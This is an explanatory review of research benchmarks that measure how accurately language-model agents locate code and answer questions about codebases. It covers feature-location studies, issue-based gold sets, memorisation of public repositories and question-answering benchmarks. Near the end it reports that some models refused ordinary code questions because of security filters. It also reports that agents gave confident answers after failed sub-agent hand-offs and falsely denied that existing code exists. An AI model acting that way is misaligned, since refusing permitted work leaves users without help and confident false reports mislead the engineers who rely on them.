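Some errors don't depend on where one thinks a feature ends. A function that doesn't exist is a false location under every rule, and any engineer who has to stop the complaints would count leaving out the gateway's limit on password-reset emails as an omission. Whether the email's text template belongs to "password reset" is largely a matter of taste, and leaving it out would do this engineer no harm.

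People disagree much less about where a feature is implemented when the question has a specific purpose. "Which settings and functions can stop a reset email from being sent?" has far fewer defensible answers than "Where is password reset?" The participants in 2007 had only a general purpose, some future modification, so their lists could easily differ.

A benchmark could also keep the individual lists and give more weight to items that several people chose. Omitting one of the 2.4 items that everyone listed is probably a mistake, but omitting one of the 20 or so that only one person listed may not be. Robillard and colleagues similarly suggest using the overlap between lists as a guide to what independent developers consider relevant, and they warn against treating any of their mappings as official.

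### Language models on feature-location data

*Feature Request Analysis and Processing* (2025) reports that feature location had already moved from matching words to comparing learned representations of meaning. Some of the first work with language models still relied on the older text techniques. In *Improving Feature Location in Source Code via Large Language Model-Based Descriptive Annotations*, Alneif (2025) had a model add descriptions to the code so that those techniques would have more text to match. Other researchers now ask the model directly where a feature is implemented.

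*Investigating LLMs for Feature Presence Prediction in Software Products* (Nguyen, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five open models could identify which features a program contains and where the code implements them. An organisation that has lost the documentation for an old email system, for example, may need to find out whether it can encrypt messages. The test used 248 variants of three small programs (an elevator, a mine pump and an email system), each written in both C and Java. The models were given a list of five to eight possible features with descriptions. The models included gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, Qwen3-Coder-480B from July 2025 and the older Llama-3.3-70B.

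The models were better at detecting features than at locating them. With the best prompt for each measure, recall was 97% for presence and 82% for location, and precision was 79% for presence and 63% for location. No single model averaged more than 65.1% recall or 53% precision on location.

The 97% recall for feature presence shows little by itself. The variants contained 800 features in total, out of about 1,600 that the lists offered, so answering "present" every time would have given 100% recall and about 50% precision. The 79% precision is more informative. It means that about one in five of the features reported as present were absent, which matters if the question is whether an old system meets a new security rule.

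These programs had between 58 and 476 lines, and in half of the setups the model saw the whole program at once, so mistakes in those setups can't come from failing to open the right file. The researchers also tried showing the model one function at a time. With location included, this raised recall by 27%, but showing the whole program gave 18% higher precision. A team that uses a model to list candidates for a person to check might accept the false locations from the one-function approach, though the number of candidates would grow quickly in a codebase with thousands of functions.

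Names in the code influenced the answers. When Nguyen and colleagues hid the feature names in the prompt but left the code unchanged, precision and recall both fell. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) calls this help from names a "keyword shortcut" and argues that it biases research on locating code. The paper proposes that the model translate the question into a formal query, which a separate program then runs on a database of facts about the code's structure. Such a query can find code that shares no words with the question if the database contains the right kind of fact.

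Some of the models' errors were arguably errors in the gold set. In the mine-pump program, the function `activatePump` starts the pump only if it finds no methane alarm. The gold set assigns it to the feature that reads the methane sensor, because the build tool adds this version of the function along with that feature. The models tended to assign it to the command that starts the pump, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that this description fits the code better. Many other errors could not be explained this way. In several cases, a model had apparently picked a feature only because the feature's name appeared in the name of a function that the code called.

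Small models did much worse when they had to work backwards from a failed test. In *Feature Localization based on Large Language Models*, Rühl (2026) gave models the code and settings of one variant and the results of running another variant's tests on it. For example, a test for a calculator that adds might expect 2 and 3 to give 5, but get 6 from a calculator that multiplies. The model had to name the lines responsible for the failure and the feature to change. In the main results, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B and Code Llama 7B each found the correct lines once. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and gpt-oss-20b never did, but they named at least some of the correct features in most cases.

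The newest of Rühl's models dates from August 2025 and all four are small, so these results are a poor guide to how a current coding agent would perform. The prompt may not have helped either, because its worked example numbers the lines from 1 to 7 and then continues with 4 and 5. But features were easier to name than to locate, as Nguyen and colleagues also found. A correct summary of what a program can do is therefore weak evidence that the line numbers beside it are correct.

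Searching becomes a problem again in larger codebases. *Toward Linking Declined Proposals and Source Code* (2026) describes a method for finding the code related to rejected proposals for the Go programming language. The model first chooses directories from a list of folder and file names, then files within those directories, and finally functions. This saves a lot of reading, but the model never returns to a directory it ruled out because of its name. Past changes can't supply a gold set for rejected proposals, because nobody made the proposed changes.

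*FeatX* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model build a map of the whole program in advance, linking each feature to its code. A user edits a feature's description, and an agent changes the code to match. On 38 real changes from existing projects, the F1 score for finding the functions to modify was 42.6% higher than that of strong language-model baselines, at a total cost of $0.07. This is a relative gain, about the size of a rise from 0.30 to 0.43, for example. Such a map could give a newcomer something to check an assistant's answer against, although both might omit the same things.

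## Benchmarks built from repaired issues

Marking features by hand takes a lot of work, and people often disagree about the result. Repaired issues are a much larger source of test cases. When a project accepts a fix, its history keeps the text of the issue, the code as it was before the fix, and the lines the fix changed. Researchers can give an agent the issue and the old code, ask it which parts of the code are relevant, and compare its answer with what the developers changed.

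### From an accepted fix to a gold set

Developers submit a fix as a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add in each file. A script can use the patch to find the functions that contain the changed lines, and those functions become the gold set. Most gold sets are small. In SWE-bench Lite they average 1.15 places per issue, according to *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*.

Such a gold set can omit code that implements the behaviour if the fix did not change it, so a correct answer can score lower on precision, as in the password-reset example.

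Researchers also choose which of the changed files to count, and that choice can change which system scores higher. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) studied 19 issues from Ansible, a program for setting up and managing many computers at once. They took the issues from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, where the gold sets for these issues contain 63 files. The pull requests that resolved the issues changed 171 files, and nearly all of the other 108 are tests or entries in the project's log of changes. With the 63-file gold set, a team of small Claude Haiku agents had an average F1 score of 0.45, and OpenAI's larger Codex 5.5 High had 0.42. With the 171-file gold set, the Haiku agents had 0.41 and Codex had 0.52.

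Two newer benchmarks also include code that a developer would need to understand but not change. For *ContextBench* (2026), experienced developers started from the accepted fixes for 1,136 issues in 66 repositories. They traced the functions that the changed code calls, the classes it builds on, and the paths that data takes through it. To test whether the traced code was sufficient, they gave GPT-5 only that code from the repository and had it attempt a fix several times. If any attempt passed the project's tests, another developer removed whatever seemed unnecessary. If none did, two more people traced the code in turn, and all three agreed on a final version.

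The tracing gave stable results for 82 issues with two equivalent fixes. The researchers traced the code from each fix, and on average the two sets shared 95% of their combined content. This is far higher than the 34% agreement between people who mapped features from scratch, but it measures agreement between two fixes, not two independent people. It mainly shows that a known fix leaves much less room for opinion than a question such as "Where is password reset?"

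Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead built the gold sets in *SWE-Explore* from agents' behaviour. They took 848 issues from 203 repositories, each resolved by agents in at least two recorded runs, and kept the lines that agents had read in every successful run. A language model proposed a few additions from code that agents had read in only some runs, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

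| Benchmark | Issues | What the gold set contains | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | Code that the fix changed | 1.15 places |
| *ContextBench* | 1,136 | The fix and the code needed to write it | 4.0 files, 460 lines |
| *SWE-Explore* | 848 | Code that successful agents read | 4.3 files, 1,578 lines |

### How much of what agents name is relevant

Each agent in *ContextBench* had to list the code it considered essential before submitting its fix. This list resembles a location claim more closely than a record of everything the agent opened would, because the agent left out some of what it had opened. Four models from 2025 worked on 500 of the issues through mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that searches with ordinary command-line tools. The researchers chose difficult issues, so the scores are probably lower than they would be for everyday questions.

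| Model | File precision | File recall | Line precision | Line recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | 30% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 72% | 37% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 59% | 53% | 31% |
| Devstral 2 | 69% | 66% | 49% | 40% |

On average, 29% of the files and 70% of the lines that GPT-5 declared were outside the gold set. Much of the line figure probably reflects how much surrounding code the model included. GPT-5 read about 119 lines at a time, while Devstral 2 read about 12. If a model cites a whole hundred-line function in which only ten lines matter, its line precision is 10%, even though it found the right function. File precision is therefore a better guide to how often a model points to an irrelevant part of the codebase.

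The software around the model also had a large effect. Running GPT-5 inside Prometheus, an agent that searches a map of the repository's structure, lowered file precision from 71% to 34% and raised file recall only from 68% to 72%. A GPT-5 score is therefore not very informative unless the agent is also named.

The noise rate in *SWE-Explore* is the closest figure to a rate of false locations. Each agent returned up to five regions (ranges of lines in a file) that it considered most relevant to the issue. The noise rate is the share of these regions that do not overlap any useful code. Useful code is the gold set plus the other code that successful runs had read. The rate was 19% for Claude Code and 25% for Codex, or about one region in a list of five. It was 91% for a traditional text-ranking method.

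Both agents ran on GPT-5.4, so the 19% is for Anthropic's software running an OpenAI model. When Zhang and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent with different models, the noise rate was 26% with GPT-5.4, 28% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47% with Gemini 3 Pro.

The noise rate could be higher or lower than the true rate of false locations. It may be too low because the scoring program discards paths that do not exist, so invented files are not counted. The program also counts a region as useful if it shares a single line with code that a successful agent read, even if the rest is irrelevant. The rate may be too high because a relevant place counts as noise if no successful agent opened it. Also, an agent that has to suggest five regions for a bug with two relevant places may add three weak guesses that it might not have offered to a person who asked a simple question.

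The first region in a list usually overlaps the gold set. The benchmark includes a score that is 1 if the first region overlaps the gold set, at most 0.8 if only a later one does, and 0 if none does. Claude Code averaged 0.963, which is possible only if its first region overlapped the gold set in at least 81% of issues. Codex averaged 0.936, which implies an overlap in at least 68%.

Despite these uncertainties, the noise rate helps in deciding whether to check a claim. The one-minute check described earlier, which catches half of all errors, saves more time on average than it takes when more than 3.3% of claims are wrong. Even if the true rate of false locations were only a third of the measured noise rate, it would still be well above that threshold. This applies only to false locations, as the benchmark measures omissions much less directly.

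### Why low line recall does not mean false statements

The five general-purpose agents in *SWE-Explore* found 64% to 68% of the gold files but only 14% to 19% of the gold lines. These results do not mean that the agents missed more than 80% of the relevant code or that they were wrong more than 80% of the time.

Recall doesn't measure whether the places an agent named are correct. Claude Code's line recall was 15%, but its line precision was 60%. Much of the low recall also comes from the size of the gold sets, which average 1,578 lines. Five regions would have to average more than 300 lines each to cover that many, so an agent that points to five functions of ordinary length will miss most of the lines however well it chooses.

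One of the benchmark's issues shows how a precise answer can get a poor score. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, the function `fowlkes_mallows_score` multiplied two large integers, and the result was too big for their number format. The faulty calculation is on one line, but the gold set has 21 lines around it and five lines from a test file. Codex returned lines 852 to 859, which include the faulty line, along with the relevant part of the test file and three other regions. Its line recall was 50% because it left out 13 of the 21 lines. CoSIL, an agent that returns whole files, had a line recall of 81% on the same issue, but a person would have had to read hundreds of lines of its answer.

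Across the whole benchmark, CoSIL had a line recall of 79%, about four times Codex's, but also a noise rate of 47%. Codex would often be more useful to a newcomer who wants to know where to look.

The gold set also differs from the set of places that implement a behaviour. Agents read tests to learn what the code should do, and they read neighbouring functions to copy the project's style. If every successful run read those lines, they are in the gold set, and an answer that leaves them out loses recall even though it omits none of the functionality. The gold set can also miss code or configuration that does implement the behaviour. If several agents resolved the password-reset issue by changing `check_reset_quota`, and the tests passed without a gateway, `gateway.yaml` might not be in the gold set. An answer that left out the second limit could then have perfect recall.

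### Places that agents leave out

File recall is a better measure of how often agents omit something important. The models in *ContextBench* left out 28% to 41% of the gold files, and the general-purpose agents in *SWE-Explore* left out 32% to 36%. The five-region limit explains only a small part of the omissions in *SWE-Explore*, since a perfect answer under that limit would have contained 92% of the files.

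Codex 5.5 High, tested in the Ansible study of June 2026, is the newest system in any of these tests. The study's gold set lists 63 files across 19 issues. Fattha and colleagues found that, over five runs, Codex named every listed file for an average of 9.2 issues. Documentation caused many of the failures. Codex gave a complete answer for an average of 3.2 of the nine issues that required a change to a documentation page, compared with 6 of the other ten. Leaving out a documentation page would not falsify a claim about where functionality lives, because the page describes behaviour without implementing it. Even on the ten issues without documentation, about four in ten answers were incomplete. Nineteen issues from one project are too few for a precise estimate, and later models may do better.

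Configuration files matter more for location claims, because a setting can control behaviour directly. In *A Benchmark for Localizing Code and Non-Code Issues in Software Projects*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that no issue in SWE-bench Lite has a configuration file in its gold set. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on SWE-bench Lite and still be unable to find a limit such as the one in `gateway.yaml`.

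Their own benchmark, MULocBench, has 1,100 issues from 46 popular Python projects. They sampled issues at random and kept those with a clear resolution, even if nobody had submitted a pull request. In 321 cases the evidence was a comment. One user, for example, wrote that a program worked after a change to the version of the numpy library in `requirements.txt`, so line 4 of that file became the gold location. Resolving the issues involved:

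- source code in 81% of cases
- documentation in 24%
- tests in 23%
- configuration in 15%
- other assets, such as text that the program sends to a language model, in 4%

The total exceeds 100% because many issues involved several types of file. In about 7% of cases, at least part of the answer was outside the project's own files, for example in another project's library or a script the user had written.

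The published scores on MULocBench are mostly of historical interest because they come from GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024). The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested could handle only Python files. On the Python part of the benchmark, the best scores for ranking every correct location in the top five were 35% for files and 22% for functions. The same agents had scored above 80% and 60% on SWE-bench Lite, though at least some of those scores were achieved with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

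To test other file types, the researchers gave the models the issue and a list of file names but not the files' contents. In one version, they also told the model what type of file to look for. Even then, the better model's top five included all the correct configuration files for only 30% of the issues that had any. A current agent can open the files and would surely do better, but how much better is unknown because the main results of ContextBench and SWE-Explore do not separate configuration files from code.

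### The right file but the wrong function

An answer can name the right file but the wrong function. In *RepoNav*, Chai, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on LocBench, a collection of 560 Python issues. When the models had only command-line tools, their top five suggestions included all the correct files for 73% of issues on average, but all the correct functions for only 44%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 84% for files and 63% for functions. That gap is still large, though smaller than for the much older Qwen2.5-72B, which had 59% and 25%.

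Between 44% and 58% of the function-level failures, depending on the model, had the right file but the wrong function. The researchers attribute this to what they call "premature anchoring". An agent finds a prominent function in the right file, such as a public entry point that calls another function to do the work, and stops before looking at the functions around it. In the password-reset example, the agent would name `request_reset` when the limit is in `check_reset_quota`, thirty lines further down.

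Confirming that `request_reset` exists would not reveal this mistake, but reading it would.

Part of the problem seems to be how search results are presented to the model. Average function-level accuracy was 48% with a search tool that returned separate code snippets, and 56% when the tool grouped results by file and showed the other functions in each file. The underlying search was the same in both cases, so a model can fail to choose the right function even when its search has brought it close.

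### Questions that do not name the code

People who report bugs often paste in an error message or mention the function that failed. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* reports that more than half of the issues in SWE-bench Lite name the file, class or function that the agent is supposed to find. An agent can find the code for such an issue with one text search. Newcomers to a codebase usually cannot provide such a name, so they ask, for example, where the program limits password reset emails.

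The same study introduced a benchmark of 225 queries that contain no names hinting at the matching code. The researchers wrote 25 descriptions of code structure and applied each to nine projects. One query is for every function that has more than 15 parameters (input values) and is not the method that sets up a new object. No word in this query is likely to appear in the matching code.

Existing tools did badly on the queries without names. LocAgent, an agent that searches a graph of the repository, was tested with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had put all the correct functions in its top five for 73% of issues on SWE-bench Lite. On the queries without names, its answers contained every correct function 12% of the time and at least one 41% of the time, and only 4% of the functions it named were correct. The researchers' own tool, which uses the formal queries described earlier, found at least one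 correct function for 85% to 89% of the queries, depending on the model.

These results show that the older tools depended heavily on names. They are weaker evidence about current agents or ordinary questions. The queries describe the form of the code, while a newcomer asks about its behaviour. A question about reset emails contains no function name, but an agent can still search for words such as "reset" and "email". A current agent could also answer the query about parameters by writing a short script to count them.

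The way the researchers built their gold set also suggests that newer agents can do much better. They collected candidate locations from agents running models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and two researchers checked each candidate. The newer models must therefore have found many of the places that the tested tools missed. But any place that all of the newer models overlooked is probably missing from the gold set too.

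A smaller test is more relevant to someone asking about a feature that may not exist. The researchers altered some queries so that nothing in the code matched them. The new tool reported no match for more than 70% of these queries. All the older tools still returned candidates, largely because they are designed to always produce a ranked list.

### How much models remember about public repositories

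Most of these benchmarks use popular open-source projects, whose code and past issues are probably in the models' training data. A model may therefore give the right location without searching the code.

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested this by giving ten OpenAI and Anthropic models the name of the repository and the text of an issue, but not the code. They asked each model for the path of one file that needed to change, and counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched any file in the accepted fix. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, was right for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. It was still right for 71% of the issues that didn't mention the path.

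The other models scored between 60% and 74%. Accuracy was lower on other sets of issues:

| Issues | Accuracy across the ten models |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% |
| Other issues from the full SWE-bench | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from three of the same repositories | 50–68% |
| Early issues from pandas and PyTorch | below 53% |

Liang and colleagues distinguish between remembering a particular issue with its fix and being familiar with a repository. The table suggests that familiarity matters more. Accuracy on newer issues was only about ten points lower than on SWE-bench Verified, so most of the models' success did not depend on having seen that exact issue. (The newer issues appeared after SWE-bench but not necessarily after the models' training, so the models may have seen some of them too.)

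An experienced user of scikit-learn who reads a complaint about `RidgeClassifierCV` could guess that the code is in `linear_model/ridge.py`, so relying on familiarity with a repository is not cheating in the ordinary sense. The researchers argue that the low scores on pandas and PyTorch, which are equally popular, show a bias towards the repositories in SWE-bench. This is plausible, but they used the earliest issues from those two projects, and a model that remembered only the current layout would give the wrong location for any file that had since moved.

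More recent models still show a similar pattern. Fattha and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the Ansible issues without access to the code. Its F1 score of 0.47 on the 19 issues from 2020 was the highest of any system tested, including agents that could search the repository. It did this by naming a few files that were usually right, but it found every file for only 4 of the 19 issues. Its score fell to 0.24 on issues from 2025 and was 0.37 on issues from 2026. If memory were the only influence, the 2026 score should have been the lowest, so the issues from the three periods probably also differ in difficulty.

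### Rewriting familiar code

Withholding the code shows what models can remember, but not how much they depend on it when they can search. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, investigated this by making familiar repositories look unfamiliar. Their system, SchrodingerRepo, changes four things while the program's behaviour stays the same:

- the wording of the issue
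- the names of files, classes and functions that belong to the project
- the order of functions within the files that the fix affects
- the way the code near the fault is written

Names change consistently throughout the repository. If "Query" becomes "Ledger" and "Set" becomes "Suite", then `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`. A translation program converts the names in the agent's commands back to the originals before the commands run. The project's tests confirm that the reordered and rewritten code behaves as before, including the bug.

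With all four changes, every model resolved fewer issues from SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Original repository | Rewritten repository | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's drop, the largest, is not directly comparable with the others because Gemini worked only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memorisation. For the other three models, the new names alone lowered success by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue made no difference to two of them and lowered DeepSeek's success by 2 points.

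With the new names, GPT-5.4-mini also took 76% more actions per issue, and DeepSeek took more than twice as many as it had with the original names. Over 80% of the extra actions were moving around the repository, searching, reading and running small experiments, rather than editing or testing. In one issue from Django, a framework for building websites, an agent submitted the same fix both times but took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones.

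Memory is one explanation for these results, but the new names may also be worse. "Query" suggests that the code fetches data, while "Ledger" suggests something else, so a programmer who had never seen Django would also find the renamed version harder to follow. Chen and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues from after its release. The model resolved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the same changes to the repository, and it took only 8% more actions with the rewritten code. This supports the memory explanation but isn't conclusive, because a loss in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five issues, which a test of this size could easily miss.

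### What this implies for private code

An engineer at a company usually asks about code that was never public, so the model has no memory of it. Scores from popular repositories are therefore probably too optimistic. None of these experiments used private code, however, and the 6.0 to 14.4 points cannot simply be subtracted as a correction, because they measure how often agents repaired issues, not how often they named the right places. SchrodingerRepo also replaced meaningful names, which private code normally keeps.

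A private codebase can also be partly familiar to an AI assistant. A company's website might use Django for sign-in and password resets but add its own rules. An assistant that knows Django's files well but knows nothing about the company's additions might describe how Django normally handles a reset and miss the file where the company replaced that behaviour. The experiments did not test this, but memory could plausibly produce a false location this way instead of preventing one. Line numbers and quotations from the company's own files offer some protection, because the model must either read the files to get them or make them up.

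The amount of searching probably matters more on private code than on public code. Of the three models that worked on all of SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek already took the most actions per issue. It doubled them when the repository became unfamiliar, and its performance fell the least. The same pattern appeared when Chen and colleagues asked 144 questions about three other rewritten repositories. GPT-5.4-mini took 18% more actions and its score fell from 70.4 to 65.7 out of 100, while DeepSeek took 43% more actions and lost about half a point. Two models are too few to show that the extra searching caused the better results. Still, a company that limits its assistant's steps to save money should test that limit on its own code, because a limit that does no harm on a famous repository could stop the search too early on an unfamiliar one.

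## Benchmarks of questions about whole codebases

The agents in the issue benchmarks returned lists of places, but people usually see location claims in written answers. Several newer benchmarks test written answers to questions about a codebase. Their scores are hard to compare. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89% on one, 62% on another and 33% on a third. The questions differ in difficulty, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring rules.

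### Where the questions come from

*SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract 127,415 questions from issues in 12 popular Python projects to find out what developers ask. About 28% were about where something is, second only to "how" questions at 35%. A model then wrote new questions following the same patterns, and experts screened and corrected them. The benchmark's first version had 576 questions. The current one has 720 about 15 projects, split evenly between "what", "why", "where" and "how".

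Models may remember popular projects, so *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 less-known ones and excludes questions that strong models could answer without the code. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses ten popular projects but tests each model with and without access to the code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers for *Code-QA-Bench* first, then a question to fit each one.

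The other two benchmarks rely more on people. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 real questions from GitHub Discussions, where users ask a project's developers for help, along with the replies marked as the accepted answers. Professional engineers wrote the questions for Codebase QnA, one of three parts of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*.

| Benchmark | Questions | Codebases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
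| *SWE-QA* | 720 | 15 | Sum of marks for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning |
| *SWE-QA-Pro* | 260 | 26 | The same five marks |
| *Code-QA-Bench* | 628 | 10 | Average of accuracy, completeness and specificity |
| *RepoProbe* | 500 | 50 | Points for each item on a weighted checklist |
| *SWE Atlas* Codebase QnA | 124 | 11 | Pass only if the answer meets every item on a checklist |

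### "Where" questions compared with the others

Peng and colleagues ran six models inside OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with at most ten steps per question. The average scores out of 100 were:

- "why" questions: 69.8
- "how" questions: 69.1
- "where" questions: 66.8
- "what" questions: 65.8

Questions about where a feature is implemented averaged 66.4. The best model overall, GPT-5.1 from November 2025, scored 68.5 on them.

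The other benchmarks don't confirm that "where" questions are harder. Lyu and colleagues found that questions about locations got consistently high scores, while questions about design reasons were much harder. In *Code-QA-Bench*, models that could read the code but not its documentation scored 86% on "where" questions, 84% on "why" and 87% on "how". Adding the documentation made a statistically clear difference only for "where" questions, of about one percentage point.

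Wording may explain some of the disagreement. One example of a feature-location question in *SWE-QA* asks where in the `AxLine` class a coordinate conversion happens. The question names the class, as many issues in SWE-bench Lite do, so little searching remains. The published examples also tend to ask where one thing happens rather than for every place that affects a behaviour, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a system can find every such place.

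These three benchmarks also use only Python projects. *RepoProbe* covers 15 programming languages. The 20 models it tested averaged 53% on Python, with a high of 58% on TypeScript and a low of 38% on QML, a language for designing user interfaces. A team that works in a less common language should probably expect more errors than the Python benchmarks suggest.

### Clear answers from models that have not seen the code

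GPT-5.1 scored 61.4 out of 100 on *SWE-QA* without access to the code, and 70.8 when it could explore the code through OpenHands. Some of the 61.4 probably comes from the model's memory of well-known projects. The scoring method also raises the result, because an answer can earn full marks for relevance and clarity while being wrong.

The separate marks in *SWE-QA-Pro* show this more plainly. Each is out of 10:

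| Model | Correctness without code | Correctness with code | Clarity without code | Clarity with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.2 | 6.9 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.3 |

Access to the code roughly doubled GPT-4.1's correctness and left its clarity unchanged. Correctness without the code was low partly because Lyu and colleagues removed the questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer from memory. But GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, which weren't used to select the questions, did about as badly. The benchmark didn't measure whether models admit that they have not seen the code, and newer models may be more willing to do so than these, which are all from 2024 or 2025.

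Specific names in an answer are not good evidence that a model has looked at the code. *Code-QA-Bench* gives up to 5 points for specificity, meaning that the answer refers to particular files, functions or classes. On 100 questions about documented behaviour, four models from 2026 scored between 3.5 and 4.1 for specificity and between 2.4 and 3.3 for accuracy without opening any files. A model can easily produce a name like `accounts/reset.py` from memory or by guessing.

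The answers to the other 528 questions are in the code itself. On these, the four models averaged 50% without access to the code and 86% with it, even though Zhang and colleagues had removed all comments and documentation.

### Why a failed answer is not a false claim

Codebase QnA has the strictest scoring. Its 124 questions cover 11 open-source projects in Go, Python, C and TypeScript, including a mail server, a terminal emulator and a scanner for leaked passwords. Engineers first spent time learning each project. They then wrote questions about:

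- how parts of the system fit together (35%)
- the cause of puzzling behaviour (30%)
- what a newcomer needs to know (23%)
- security (9%)
- how to use a library (3%)

One question asks what the mail server does when a destination stops responding: which connection attempts it makes, how long each takes to time out, and which log entries mark a retry or the final failure. Reading the code is usually not enough to answer such questions, so the agent has to build the program, run it and observe what happens.

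Each question comes with a checklist of facts that a correct answer must contain. The average is 10.5 items according to Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, and 12.3 according to the leaderboard page. An answer passes only if it satisfies the whole list. GPT-5.5 led in May 2026 with 45.4%, but several models have since overtaken it:

| Model | Agent software | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
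| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 63.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 60.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 57.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | mini-SWE-agent | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 45.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | mini-SWE-agent | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 33.3% |

The leaderboard has no result for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The published margins of error are about five percentage points, so the top four are hard to tell apart. These margins are probably too narrow for predicting scores on new questions, because they were calculated as if three attempts at the same question were attempts at three different questions.

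A pass rate of 63% does not mean that 37% of what Opus 5 wrote was false. Suppose a checklist has ten items, and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all ten right is

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

So a model that gets 92% of the individual facts right would fail more than half of the questions. With 10.5 items per question, Opus 5's pass rate corresponds to getting about 96% of items right.

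An agent that misunderstands a system will usually miss several items at once, so real items are not independent. The share of items right would be only 63% if every failed answer had missed every item, and again about 96% if every failed answer had missed exactly one. The pass rate alone isn't enough to determine where the actual share falls between these two figures.

An answer can also fail for missing an item without stating anything false. One question is about why replies sent through SimpleLogin, an email-forwarding service, sometimes reach the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts that shared a reply address, sent four test replies and correctly recorded where each one went. It failed because it never tested an address that matched no contact. Its answer would still have been useful to a developer looking for the cause of the misdirected emails.

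According to Scale Labs, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused an unusual number of questions because the questions triggered their security filters. Each refusal counts as zero, which may be why Fable 5 scored only 39%, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8.

The pass rate mostly measures recall, because most checklist items describe facts that an answer should contain and only some describe things it should not. Longer answers therefore have an advantage. The top models in an earlier round wrote more than 1,200 words per answer, and models that wrote more tended to pass more often. Someone who asks where the reset limit is would prefer three correct sentences, but an answer that short would rarely satisfy a ten-item checklist.

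The same agent can also pass a question on one attempt and fail it on the next. Across the three parts of *SWE Atlas*, GPT-5.4 in Codex passed 43% of single attempts but passed all three attempts on only 29% of tasks.

### What kinds of statement fail most

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct estimate of false claims. The researchers ran four models on all 720 questions in *SWE-QA*, using two kinds of search. In one, the model looked up passages in an index of the code. In the other, a planning agent handed the search to a sub-agent, which used text search and read files. Answers scoring below 50 out of 100 counted as failures. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the failures by what was wrong, and checked a sample of 400 themselves.

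Their counts give these shares of all answers, not just of the failures:

| Main problem | Index search | Sub-agent search |
|---|---|---|
| Described the wrong code or mechanism | 10.6% | 14.5% |
| Made a false statement about the right code | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Denied that existing code exists | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Left out most of the required detail | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Gave no answer | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| All failures | 21.9% | 34.4% |

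The first row is the closest these benchmarks come to a rate of false locations in written answers, but it is only a rough guide. Some answers in that row named the right place but described the wrong mechanism, and some answers that scored above 50 surely contained a false location. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B, all well behind current models. Still, both figures are far above the 3.3% break-even point for a one-minute check.

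A denial such as "there is no such code" is a claim about the whole codebase, like "nowhere else". About one answer in thirty was a false denial of this kind, and an engineer who believed it might duplicate existing code.

Of the failures with sub-agent search, 42% arose when the planner and the sub-agent exchanged work. In about nine out of ten of these, the planner still wrote a fluent and confident answer. But Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues used a general-purpose agent framework, and other agents may handle the exchange better. On Codebase QnA, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33% of its attempts in Claude Code, where it used sub-agents in 96% of attempts, and 30% in mini-SWE-agent, which has no sub-agents. That difference is too small to show that sub-agents help, but it gives no sign that they do much harm there.

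Invented names seem to be a small part of the problem. Yang and colleagues had a model sort the answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and a Claude model that scored below 60% on *RepoProbe*. On average:

- 33% found the relevant code but misread it
- 28% were vague or incomplete
- 19% missed relevant files
- 16% proposed a change to the code instead of explaining it
- 4% referred to something that does not exist

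Each answer went into only one group, so some answers in the other groups may also have contained invented names. Checking only that a function exists would probably still catch few of these errors.

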